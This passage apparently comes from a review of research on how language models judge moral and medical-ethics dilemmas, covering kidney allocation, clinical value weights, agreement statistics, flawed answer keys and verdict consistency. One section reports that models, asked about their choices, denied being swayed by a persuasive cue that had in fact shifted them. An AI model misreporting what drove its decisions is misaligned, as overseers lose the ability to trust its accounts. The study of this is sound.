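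Reasoning widened the gap, though not in every model. It raised ratings of responsibility in five of the seven models that can run with or without reasoning. It also raised the share of random draws from 81.5% to 88.0%, mainly because of two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's choices of A fell from 32.8% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five hardly ever chose A in either mode.

Some models departed from the overall pattern. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A and never drew at random. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to people's answers, but gave the kidney to B in about 20% of cases.

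These results seem to contradict the earlier finding that models rarely toss coins. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the cases explain the difference. The earlier patients differed in age, dependents or drinking, and nothing in the prompt ruled out a medical reason to prefer the lighter drinker. In the new cases, the patients' prospects are equal and only their past behaviour differs. The models seem to decide readily when they treat a difference as relevant, and draw lots otherwise. The wording of the option doesn't explain the results, because five of the newer models still chose "flip a coin" 73.5% of the time. However, the researchers did not give the newer models the old pairs, so a change between generations could also be part of the explanation.

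### A defect or a defensible position?

The random draws are errors for a builder who wants to reproduce the public's verdicts, but they may be defensible if the aim is verdicts that can be justified. Giving B a smaller chance of a kidney because B is responsible for smoking is justified only if doctors may use scarce treatment to hold patients to account, and many people reject that view. They can argue that the two patients should have equal chances because both need the kidney equally and would benefit equally. Nearly a third of the human respondents also chose the random draw, and Hosseini and colleagues note that there is no consensus in favour of allocating treatment by past behaviour.

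They also argue that the models hold a stable commitment to fair procedure. To support this, they examined the written reasoning of five configurations. In 97% of the answers where a model rated B highly responsible and still drew lots, the text acknowledged B's responsibility and then appealed to fairness. For the two GPT models, they used explanations written on request, because OpenAI does not release the models' internal reasoning.

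This evidence doesn't establish where the commitment comes from. Developers train models to avoid answers that look discriminatory. Hosseini and colleagues think this training cannot explain the whole pattern, because the models also describe the alternative as unfair. But such training could produce both the choice and the justification.

The models also did not apply the principle consistently. If past behaviour should not count, it should make no difference whether B knew the risks. Yet the models chose A 24.2% of the time when B knew and 7.5% when B could not easily have known. Random draws also fell from 83% to 64% when each question was asked in a separate conversation. The principle is defensible, but a builder who agrees with it should write it into the system as a rule rather than rely on the model to apply it.

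A doctor could also misjudge such a model. If its output matches the doctor's view that a patient is responsible, the doctor might expect the recommendation to follow from that view and not notice that it depends on a principle the doctor does not share.

### Which values the models favour in clinical decisions

Chandak and colleagues went beyond kidneys and used 50 medical dilemmas. In one, a doctor must choose between holding a psychiatric patient against their will and discharging them. Twenty-five US doctors answered each case once, and 12 language models answered each case ten times.

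In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the doctors chose the same option. The typical model still gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. Its answers varied no more on cases that divided the doctors than on the others. The models' written advice usually mentioned values on both sides before recommending an option, so a reader might think the decision was close when the model would almost always have given the same answer.

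To infer which values drove the choices, the researchers labelled each option as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or neutral towards (0) autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. They then fitted a weight for each value, much as the Bradley–Terry model does. Suppose one option promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, and the other does the reverse. The options differ by +2 on autonomy and −2 on beneficence. If autonomy has a weight of 1.0 and beneficence 0.5, the log-odds of choosing the first option are 2 × 1.0 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is a probability of 73%. Finally, the researchers converted the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

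The doctors as a group gave autonomy 43.7% of the weight. Four models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave it between 6.1% and 12.8%, and were further from the group than 95% of individual doctors. The other eight models fell within the doctors' range, but this test is easy to pass because each doctor's weights come from only 50 answers, and for 14 of the 25 doctors the data could not rule out equal weights for all four values.

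The labels are uncertain too. When other doctors relabelled the options, they agreed with one another only 59% of the time. With the new labels, the value with the largest share stayed the same for six of the 12 models. The models' ranking by distance from the doctors changed much less, so the study is better evidence about which models differ from doctors than about any model's exact priorities.

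Zhao and colleagues found less variety among models in 208 dilemmas about rare diseases. All 11 models favoured justice, choosing the option labelled with it in 57% to 70% of the cases that had one. Most of these choices were for distributing resources equally rather than helping the neediest or correcting disadvantage. The study did not give the cases to a panel of doctors, so it can't show whether doctors would choose differently. It also recorded only one answer per case.

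The choices varied with who made the decision in the story. For the GPT models, the odds of choosing the autonomy option were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did. At that ratio, a model that chose autonomy in 30% of committee cases would choose it in about 71% of individual ones. Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias, but different decision-makers appeared in different stories, and committees mostly dealt with shared resources. To isolate the effect, a builder would have to change only the decision-maker in each story.

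Where binding rules exist, a builder can check a model's answers against them instead of people's preferences. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, wrote 906 open questions based on Chinese regulations on assisted reproduction. They counted an answer as unsafe if it contradicted the rules, encouraged something illegal or dangerous, or left out a necessary warning. The rate of unsafe answers ranged from 3.75% for the largest version of DeepSeek-R1 to 29.91% for a much smaller version. A fine-tuned language model marked the answers and was right about 90% of the time on the safety questions. That is accurate enough to separate the best model from the worst, but not to measure a rate as low as 3.75%.

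### Driving dilemmas

Takemoto put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2024). A larger study by Takemoto and bin Ahmad, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), reports that larger models come closer to human preferences on matters such as age, social status, species and obeying the law. The improvement follows a power law, so multiplying a model's size by a given factor always shrinks the remaining difference from human preferences by the same proportion. If a tenfold increase removed a fifth of the difference, for example, a hundredfold increase would remove 36%.

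The kidney cases show the opposite trend. In Hosseini and colleagues' analysis of written reasoning, the most capable models drew lots in 98% of cases and the lighter ones in 72%, so the more capable models were further from the human majority. A builder therefore cannot assume that a larger model will match people better in a new domain.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) evaluates models on driving dilemmas. The passenger may be the respondent, a relative, a co-worker or someone else, which can reveal whether a model recommends one rule for strangers and another for itself or its family. The instructions also tell the model that nobody is actually harmed. A developer who borrows this design should test the model without that reassurance, because a deployed system would not receive it.

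### Old models and new ones

Developers replace language models faster than researchers can study them. These are the models in the medical studies:

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| *Who Gets the Kidney?* (main tests) | GPT-4o; Claude 3.5 Haiku; Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro; Gemma 3 27B; Llama 3.3 70B; DeepSeek-V3 and R1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o, 4.1, 5 and OSS-20B; Claude 4 Sonnet; Gemini 2.5 Flash; Gemma 3 27B; Llama 3.3 70B; Qwen3 14B; Mistral Small 3.2; DeepSeek-V3 |
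| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo; Claude 3.7 Sonnet; DeepSeek-R1 (two sizes); Qwen 2.5 (two sizes); Doubao; Jingyiqianxun |
| Chandak and colleagues | GPT-5.2; Claude Opus 4.5; Gemini 3 Pro; Grok 4; Kimi K2; Sonar Pro; Mistral Large; Ernie 4.5; four others |
| Hosseini and colleagues | GPT-5.5, 5.4-mini and OSS-120B; Claude Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5; Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite; Gemma 4 31B; DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Flash; Llama 4 Scout; Llama 3.3 70B |

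By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released newer models than any of these. The finding that models nearly always repeat their answers has held up best, since Chandak and colleagues replicated it with a later generation of models and different dilemmas. Models also rarely declined to choose in those dilemmas, but that finding did not hold in Hosseini and colleagues' kidney cases. None of the later studies in the table repeated the original comparisons of age, drinking and dependents, so current Claude models may not share Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference for patients with fewer children. A builder should run the comparison on the exact version they plan to use, and again whenever the developer updates it.

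## Testing agreement with human judges

Builders usually test a finished system on cases that people have also judged. The agreement score is the percentage of cases in which the system's verdict matches the human verdict. The score depends on which cases and judges were chosen as well as on the system, so the same percentage can mean very different things in different tests.

### Agreement beyond chance

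Suppose ethicists judge 100 proposed treatments, accepting 80 and rejecting 20. A system that accepts everything scores 80%, although it cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one. A second system accepts 85 of them:

| | Ethicists accept | Ethicists reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System accepts | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| System rejects | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

It agrees with the ethicists on 75 acceptances and 10 rejections, so it scores 85%. If it had picked its 85 acceptances at random, it would on average have agreed on 0.85 × 80 = 68 acceptances and 0.15 × 20 = 3 rejections, or 71 cases. Cohen's kappa applies the same correction for chance that Keswani and colleagues used to measure drift:

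(0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the system that accepts everything has a kappa of 0. The second system's 85% agreement and kappa of 0.48 don't show that it accepts half of the proposals the ethicists rejected. A hospital most needs that figure if wrongly accepting a treatment does more harm than wrongly rejecting one.

Kappa can also mislead. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, compared three language models with the majority verdict of five doctors on 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy. Gemini 1.5 matched the doctors in 22 cases, for a kappa of 0. LLaMA 3.1 matched them in 26, for a kappa of 0.14, and GPT-4o in 27, for a kappa of 0.32. These figures imply a chance level of about 52% for LLaMA and 43% for GPT-4o. At LLaMA's chance level, GPT-4o's kappa would have been about 0.19, so the one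 extra match doesn't explain the gap. With two possible answers, the chance level falls below 50% only if one side mostly says yes and the other mostly says no. GPT-4o's kappa was higher mainly because its balance of answers was the reverse of the doctors'. Readers can see this kind of difference in a table of counts like the one above.

Mugu and colleagues then revised their prompts until agreement stopped improving, and reported 38 to 40 matches on the same 44 cases. In one case, a teacher brings in a nine-year-old with a broken elbow that needs non-urgent surgery. Gemini answered yes when asked whether the surgeon can proceed, but no after the question was changed to whether the surgeon has "the necessary consent and authority". The new wording nearly gives away the answer. The improved scores show how well the prompts fit these 44 cases, but testing whether they work elsewhere would require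 new cases.

A system's score is easier to interpret next to the judges' agreement with one another, provided both figures are calculated in the same way. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave seven language models 500 short moral questions, each of which three people had also judged. The best three models matched the majority 88% to 89% of the time, and pairs of people matched each other 88% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the majority of three people is a steadier target than one person. With two possible answers, 88% agreement between pairs means that each person matched the majority about 94% of the time on average, partly because their own vote counted towards it. Comparing the system with each judge separately would be fairer.

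The kappas in this study are even harder to compare. The best model had a kappa of 0.86 and people had 0.76, although their raw agreement was almost equal. These kappas imply chance agreement of 22% for the model and 51% for people, perhaps because the calculation for the models pooled questions with different answer labels. If chance agreement were 51% for the model too, its kappa would be about 0.77.

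### Matching the majority or the spread

If 60% of people would give a kidney to patient A and 40% to patient B, a system that always chooses A matches the majority but overstates support for A by 40 percentage points. A system that chooses A at random 60% of the time matches the spread of opinion, but by the calculation used earlier for people who waver, it agrees with a randomly chosen person only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for the first system. No system can do best on both measures when opinion is divided, so a builder should choose based on the system's purpose, matching the majority for an adviser that gives one verdict and the spread for a system meant to show a committee how opinion divides.

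*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) points out that matching the majority's preference is necessary but not sufficient for matching the spread of people's preferences. Even the strongest models often failed to match the majority. When between 80% and 90% of people preferred the same action, these models chose it only 80-odd per cent of the time.

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how closely models match the spread of human judgments on 1,618 personal dilemmas from an online forum where readers judge whether the writer behaved acceptably. They put each dilemma to a model once for every human judgment, about 32 times on average, and compared the shares of "acceptable" answers. For the best single models, the shares differed by an average of 25 percentage points. The difference was small when people nearly all agreed and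 rose to about 34 points when they were evenly divided, because the models often kept giving one answer, usually "acceptable".

Not all of that difference comes from the models. With 32 answers on each side, even a model that perfectly imitated an evenly divided public would differ from it by about 10 points by chance. Also, people had judged the original dilemmas, while Russo and colleagues gave the models rewritten versions so that they could not simply recall the forum's answers.

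Two judges can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In one of Machidon and colleagues' questions, someone who should pay cash at a toll booth offers the excuse "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classed it as morally wrong. Machidon and colleagues stress that a model's stated reason may not be what caused its answer, but a builder could still use it to choose further tests, such as excuses that are irrelevant but innocent. All three people rejected having walked a dog yesterday as an excuse for not walking it, while one model accepted the excuse.

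### GenEth's Ethical Turing Test

GenEth learned its principles from an ethicist's verdicts. Anderson and Anderson tested these principles by comparing GenEth's answers with those of five ethicists. They called this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by comparing its answers with a person's. A machine passes if a "significant number" of its answers match the ethicists' answers, but they set no threshold.

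The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from. Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched GenEth's. The project's own ethicist agreed with GenEth on all 28 questions. The other four agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21, or 85% overall.

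A majority of the five ethicists agreed with GenEth on every question, and Anderson and Anderson take this as evidence of consensus. But the 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions. Since the majority always agreed, no question can have had more than two disagreements, so six must have had exactly two. On those six, the four outside ethicists split evenly, and the majority depended on the project's own ethicist.

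The 88% agreement also combines results from training cases and new cases. On training cases, GenEth reproduces the verdicts it learned, so agreement there shows that other ethicists share the original judgment. Only the new cases test whether the principle generalises. The driving domain had just two, one about mild speeding and one about braking for a bale of hay.

When builders choose the questions, a low score is strong evidence against the system, because they could have chosen questions that avoided it. A high score shows that outside judges accept the system's answers to those questions, but not how often they would accept its answers in use, because the questions are not a sample of the situations it would face. For example, none of the eight driving questions has a driver leaving the lane to avoid a pedestrian, the case in which GenEth's principle ranks hitting and missing the pedestrian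 equally.

Anderson and Anderson expected to improve the score by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. This could remove misunderstandings, but it could also direct the judges' attention to the features GenEth uses and away from anything it leaves out.

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, observed that machine ethics had no shared tests, so results applied only to the conditions each system's builders had set up. Builders can still ask people outside the project to choose new test cases after training has finished.

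### When the answer key may be wrong

Shared tests for language models now exist in medicine, but their results are only as reliable as their answer keys. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on heart care, including 215 ethics questions with five options each. Sixteen cardiologists chose the best answers and wrote plausible wrong ones, and two senior colleagues reviewed every question. On the ethics questions, the models averaged 17.3%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The best model, Grok 4.3, got 44 right, one more than expected from guessing.

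Li and colleagues list several possible explanations: hard scenarios, ambiguous options, errors in the answer key or in the order of the options, faulty processing of the models' answers, and poor reasoning. They could not tell from the overall scores which of these applied, and they call for experts to check every question.

Poor reasoning alone is an unlikely explanation. *PrinciplismQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,182 multiple-choice questions about medical ethics, on which a range of mostly older models scored between 58% and 75%. The two tests have different questions, but a scrambled answer key would produce this kind of sudden drop to the level of guessing, because even a perfect system would score only about 20% on it.

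Draft questions often contain errors. Two experts reviewed each of Hong and colleagues' roughly 2,500 draft multiple-choice questions, which led to 393 revisions and 318 deletions. A builder can look for remaining errors by having ethicists answer the questions without seeing the key, then rechecking any question where the ethicists, or several strong models, agree on an answer that differs from the key.

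A high score can be just as misleading. *PersianMedQA* (2025), a test based on Iranian medical exams, reports that a model shown the four answer options but not the question still chose correctly on 46.8% of the medical ethics questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Options that mention informed consent tend to be right, and options that involve withholding information from a patient tend to be wrong. Running a test without the questions shows how much of a score comes from such clues.

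Some researchers compare models without an answer key. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) compared five models only with one another on 60 medical dilemmas. Pairs of models agreed 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.55. The researchers draw no conclusion about which answers were correct, and agreement between models would be weak evidence of correctness anyway. In Mugu and colleagues' first test, the three models agreed with one another (kappa of 0.73) almost as well as the doctors did (0.77), yet agreed poorly with the doctors.

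### LaCroix's objection

Some philosophers doubt that an answer key for moral dilemmas makes sense. LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that dilemmas such as the trolley problem are thought experiments, which philosophers use to find out what their intuitions depend on. Most people would divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone in front of it to stop it. Comparing the two cases helps identify the difference that matters. Philippa Foot, who introduced the problem in 1967, was writing about abortion, and trolleys let her examine the same moral structure without people's strong views on that subject.

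If your intuitions differ between the cases, such an exercise offers a possible explanation, but it does not establish which action is right. In LaCroix's view, dilemmas have no right answer by design, so marking a machine's answers as correct or incorrect is a category mistake. LaCroix accepts that survey answers can measure whether people would find a decision acceptable, but objects to presenting that as a measure of whether the decision is ethical.

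LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, extend the argument to all tests of ethical behaviour. Such a test presupposes that moral facts exist and that its makers know them, and philosophers dispute both. Even if moral facts exist, no test can include every rare situation a machine might face.

The word "dilemma" has two meanings. It can mean a case like the trolley problem, which is meant to set intuitions against each other. In a weaker sense, it can mean a case like a patient's refusal of treatment, where there is a moral reason against each action but one action may still be clearly better. In MedEthEx's antibiotic case, for example, ethicists can recognise a moral reason against accepting the refusal and still agree on accepting it. Anderson and Anderson maintain, against relativists, that ethicists agree on many particular cases.

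A test on agreed cases also does not need to assume that moral facts exist. It can measure whether a system reproduces the considered judgment of a named group of experts without establishing whether those experts are right. LaCroix similarly grants that a survey can measure acceptability.

This reply does not justify using trolley problems as tests with right answers. It also applies only where experts actually agree, and GenEth's outside ethicists split evenly on six of 28 questions. It does not address the point about rare situations either, because a system can match the experts on every agreed case in a test and fail on one that nobody thought to include.

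### What a report of agreement must state

- who the judges were, how many there were, and whether any of them had worked on the system
- who chose the cases and when, with a separate score for cases the system had not learned from
- the number of matches and mismatches for each verdict, and the score for always giving the most common one
- how often the judges agreed with one another and, because people's own answers vary, with themselves
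- whether the target was the majority, individual judges or the spread of opinion
- who checked the answer key, and how the system scored with the cases removed
- the margin of error, which is wide in small tests (after Mugu and colleagues' revisions, GPT-4o's kappa of 0.77 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.96)

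## Testing whether similar cases get similar verdicts

A system can match its judges' verdicts on nine test cases in ten and still give opposite verdicts on two similar cases. To catch this, builders need a separate requirement that two verdicts differ only if the cases differ in a morally relevant feature. For example, if a patient gets a kidney on Monday, a patient in the same position should get one on Tuesday, regardless of the patient's name or how the clerk worded the file.

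The main ethical theories all support the requirement to treat similar cases alike. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum point out in *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) that duty-based ethics needs rules that apply to everyone alike, consequence-based ethics needs a stable ranking of outcomes, and virtue ethics needs a steady character. The test works without an answer key, so it avoids much of the dispute about whether dilemmas have right answers, but it needs a list of relevant features. People who disagree about whether dependents should count will also disagree about whether a verdict that changes with the number of dependents fails the test.

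### Five changes to one case

Suppose a language model must choose between patient A, who has three children and has waited one year for a kidney, and patient B, who has no children and has waited seven. A builder can test it in five steps:

1. Repeat the identical case.
2. Reword it, so that "has waited seven years" becomes "joined the list seven years ago".
3. Change an irrelevant detail, such as the patients' names or the order in which they appear.
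4. Change the format of the question, for example by asking for the reason before the verdict.
5. Change a relevant feature, such as the number of children or the length of the wait.

The verdict should stay the same through the first four steps and sometimes change in the fifth. Nobody can say exactly how short B's wait must be before A should get the kidney, but a builder can usually say which patient a change should favour. If having children counts in a patient's favour, adding a child to B's description must never switch the verdict from B to A. A system that fails this check is inconsistent, whatever the right cutoff for waiting time is.

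Other kinds of system need a different version of the test. MedEthEx and a weighted sum repeat the same calculation every time and don't take the wording as input, so they pass the first two steps automatically. Variation comes from the people who enter the case, and a builder can measure it by having two of them encode the same patient separately. For an agent trained by reward, an irrelevant change might be a larger reward for a shortcut that breaks a norm, since the norm applies regardless of the reward.

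### The noise floor

The flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict changes when the builder alters the case in a specified way. The noise floor is the share whose verdict changes when the identical case is repeated. Suppose rewording 100 cases changes eight verdicts. If repeating the original cases changes one, the new wording probably caused most of the flips. If repeating them also changes eight, there is no sign that the wording had any effect. People have a noise floor too. In the largest study, their answers to repeated kidney cases differed from their usual ones 6% to 20% of the time.

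A system's total score can stay steady while many of its individual verdicts change. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines this problem in a non-moral task, in which language models grade other models' answers. Rerunning the same set-up altered 21.2% of the individual outcomes, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the total score moved by only about one point. Similarly, a system that gives 60% of a hospital's kidneys to younger patients on two runs may give many of them to different people each time. The study recommends reporting both the total score and the changes in individual outcomes, and comparing the effect of every change of set-up with that of an unchanged rerun.

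A low noise floor does not prove consistency, either. A language model's answers hardly vary at temperature 0, but it may still give one verdict whenever the prompt contains "has waited seven years" and the opposite verdict whenever it contains "joined the list seven years ago".

### Everyday dilemmas retold

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Each model judged each original story three times, and its most common answer became the reference verdict. It then judged 11 altered versions once each, for a total of 129,156 judgments across the four models.

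The alterations, written by a fifth model, were of three kinds:

- Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather. They flipped 7.5% of verdicts.
- Changes of viewpoint retold the story without the forum's jargon, either in the first person or as a neutral account of "the main person". They flipped 24.3%.
- Persuasive additions included a claim that friends had taken the narrator's side. They flipped 10.8%.

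Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits had little effect beyond noise, because the models contradicted themselves on 4% to 13% of the original stories. But that range is the share of stories on which three runs were not unanimous, whereas the flip rate for edited stories is the share on which one new run differed from the most common verdict of three. If a model departs from its usual verdict on a story 10% of the time, always in favour of the same alternative, three runs will fail to be unanimous 27% of the time, but a fourth run will differ from the most common verdict only about 12% of the time.

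With two possible verdicts, a floor measured in the same way as the flips would be between a third and two-thirds of the published one. The last column of this table gives that estimate:

| Model | Surface flips | Viewpoint flips | Published noise floor | Comparable floor (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% | 1–3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% | 2–4% |
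| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% | 4–9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% | 3–7% |

On this estimate, surface edits did affect three of the four models, though not by much. For DeepSeek, noise could explain all the flips.

Some of the flips may also have been justified. One "surface" edit removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a story about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. Those details were probably relevant. Two reviewers checked 100 altered stories and agreed that the central conflict survived in all of them, but one marked unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

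The viewpoint result is far too large to be noise, but the change in viewpoint may not be the only cause. The retold stories also replaced the forum's abbreviations with answer labels such as "Main_At_Fault", so some of the changed verdicts may come from the format of the question. Separating the two effects would require testing the original stories with the new labels.

Even a one-sentence persuasive addition can reverse a verdict. In one story, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one, but three blamed him when "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question. Across all the stories, this kind of self-defence made models slightly more likely to blame the narrator.

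### Changing only the question

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested how the format of the prompt affects verdicts, using 1,200 original and altered stories. Two formats with fixed answer labels produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time, or 0.55 agreement after correction for chance. On the 100 unaltered stories, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system message, where a developer puts standing instructions, changed 22.5%. The wording of the published instructions also differs slightly between these formats, so position alone may not explain the 22.5% change.

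These rates are not directly comparable with the 7.5% for surface edits. The researchers chose the 1,200 stories so that GPT-4.1 had given each of four verdicts equally often. In the full set, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable. The format test therefore has a larger share of unstable verdicts than the full set, and the full set's noise floor is probably too low for this test.

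When the models received the story without an instruction to judge it, 55% of verdicts changed. Another model sorted these free answers into the five categories, and it matched two human reviewers on only 48% and 56% of the answers they checked. The reviewers matched each other on 68%. The sorting may therefore account for much of the 55%. Some of the change was real, since about a fifth of the free answers offered advice without blaming or clearing anyone.

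### From everyday conflicts to narrow domains

A model can change its verdict in more ways on an everyday conflict than on a kidney case, because it chooses among five verdicts instead of two. Of the verdict changes that followed alterations to the story, 42% did not affect whether the narrator was to blame, such as a move from "everyone is to blame" to "the narrator is to blame". Unlike a hospital record of two patients, an everyday conflict is also told by a narrator with a stake in the verdict. A neutral retelling removes clues to the narrator's honesty, so a careful human reader might judge it differently too.

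On the other hand, people may consult a system in a narrow domain mainly about close cases, where flips are most common. The percentages from the forum stories therefore can't predict a kidney adviser's flip rate, but they are a good reason for its builder to test the question format as well as the description of the patients.

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence from a narrow domain. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, chose which of two groups to save from death. The groups had one to ten members and differed in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness. Rerunning the same prompts changed the share of choices for a group by 1.1 percentage points on average. Adding a short cue, such as "It would make me really happy if you favored" one group, changed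 it by 15.0 points. More individual choices may have flipped than these figures show, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the overall share.

Of the statistically significant effects, 17.7% went in the opposite direction to the cue. In one comparison between five young people and six old people, DeepSeek usually saved the six old people, but a cue in favour of the old made it save the young in six of eight trials.

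Blandfort and colleagues then asked models about a sample of choices from this task and another benchmark. In 78% of cases where a cue had pushed choices the wrong way, the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected them, so a builder can't find out whether a detail matters by asking the model.

### Newer models and smaller tests

Newer models seem steadier. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without reasoning mode. In both modes, every model gave both versions the same yes-or-no verdict in at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrased dilemmas. Madur therefore rejects the hypothesis that rewording flips a non-trivial number of verdicts.

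Ten pairs are too few to support that conclusion. Even a perfect score is compatible with a true flip rate of up to about 31%. Across all models and modes, verdicts flipped in 6 of 100 comparisons. That 6% rate is only slightly lower than the 7.5% for surface edits in the forum stories, where the models also had more verdicts to choose from. The 100 comparisons reuse the same ten pairs, so they are weak evidence about other dilemmas. Verdicts changed at a similar rate when the same case was repeated without edits, varying on 0 to 7 of the study's 100 cases, depending on the model and mode.

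The same study changed details such as a person's race, religion or occupation in ten further dilemmas, with three versions of each. Without reasoning, the models gave inconsistent verdicts on one to three of the ten. With reasoning, every model was inconsistent on one. The improvement is encouraging but rests on very few cases. Some of the changed details, such as age or criminal history, could also be relevant in some dilemmas.

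*Incoherent by Design?* appears to reach the opposite conclusion, with contradiction rates of up to 78%, but its published rates amount to 18% overall. Nokhiz and colleagues wrote four scenarios and, for each, three questions in the spirit of each of three ethical theories. They put these to three small models, none of them a frontier system. The 78% is the average for one scenario under one theory, where seven of nine pairs of answers conflicted. Across all scenarios and theories, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted.

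Many of the questions differed in meaning, not just wording. In the scenario behind the 78%, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her he is at the shops. One question describes this lie as a violation of the duty to be truthful and asks whether it is morally correct. Another describes telling her the truth as putting a rule before the duty to protect her, and asks whether that is correct. A consistent person could answer no to both on a strict view of each duty, or yes to one and no to the other.

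The researchers compared the logical structure of the answers as well as their verdicts. They counted one pair as conflicting even though both answers were sympathetic to the lie, because one made the lie's rightness depend on motives and consequences while the other called for weighing honesty against harm. The study did not repeat identical questions, so its results can't separate the effect of a question's emphasis from random variation between answers. It shows that small models' stated reasons shift with the emphasis of the question, but not that 78% of their verdicts would flip.

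### The same reasoning for every dilemma

A system can also fail by changing its reasoning too little from one dilemma to another. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on six classic dilemmas, including whether to steal food and whether a doctor should tell the truth. Other models rated each explanation on Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which runs from avoiding punishment (stage 1) to following universal principles (stage 6). They placed 86% of the answers at stages 5 and 6, compared with about 20% for human adults. The average stage barely changed between dilemmas, ranging from 5.28 for stealing food to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

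Kasat and colleagues infer that the models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning and use it whatever the problem. The result is suggestive, but the scale measures the style of a justification, not the verdict. A model could appeal to human dignity both when it accepts a patient's refusal and when it overrides one, and both verdicts could be right. Nearly all the scores were also at the top of the scale, which left little room for variation. Some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage, which is more direct evidence of a fault.

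A system that accepts every refusal of treatment has a flip rate of zero under rewording, irrelevant details and new formats. To detect this excessive uniformity, a builder has to change a relevant feature and check whether the verdict changes. A builder could collect 50 pairs of cases in which ethicists agree that one difference should reverse the verdict, such as a refusal that is fully autonomous in one case and caused by a delusion in the other. The builder should report the share of pairs in which the system fails to reverse its verdict alongside the flip rate.

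### Causes and remedies

Inconsistent verdicts have different causes in different kinds of system:

| Cause | Systems most affected | How it shows | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | Rules and weights with a fixed case description | Experts give opposite verdicts on cases with the same description | Contradiction checks, contrasting pairs |
| User's grading | Rules about graded duties | Two users enter the same case differently and get opposite advice | Independent second grading, a warning when one grade decides the verdict |
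| Case near the boundary | Weights, neural networks, language models | Repeats disagree, or a tiny change reverses the verdict | Abstention |
| Penalty fixed elsewhere | Agents trained by reward | The agent keeps a norm in one world and breaks it in another | Testing with larger rewards, ranking norms |
| Wording or format | Language models | Equivalent questions get conflicting answers | Averaging over different wordings, free-text answers |

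If case descriptions leave out a relevant feature, a system gives the same verdict to cases that differ only in that feature. For example, a system whose descriptions of kidney patients omit dependents passes every test except the one that changes dependents. GenEth's contradiction check finds such gaps when two verdicts clash, and Guarini's contrasting pairs help people judge whether a difference has been given the right weight. The evidence that either method works is a small number of worked examples.

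Grading errors are easier to find in a system like MedEthEx, because a program can try the neighbouring grades before it answers. The equivalent check for agents trained by reward is to increase the reward for breaking a norm.

Some verdicts near a decision boundary will unavoidably flip after a small change in the case, as in the earlier kidney example, where four more years of life reversed the verdict. Passing such cases to a person, or drawing lots, keeps a small change from completely reversing the outcome.

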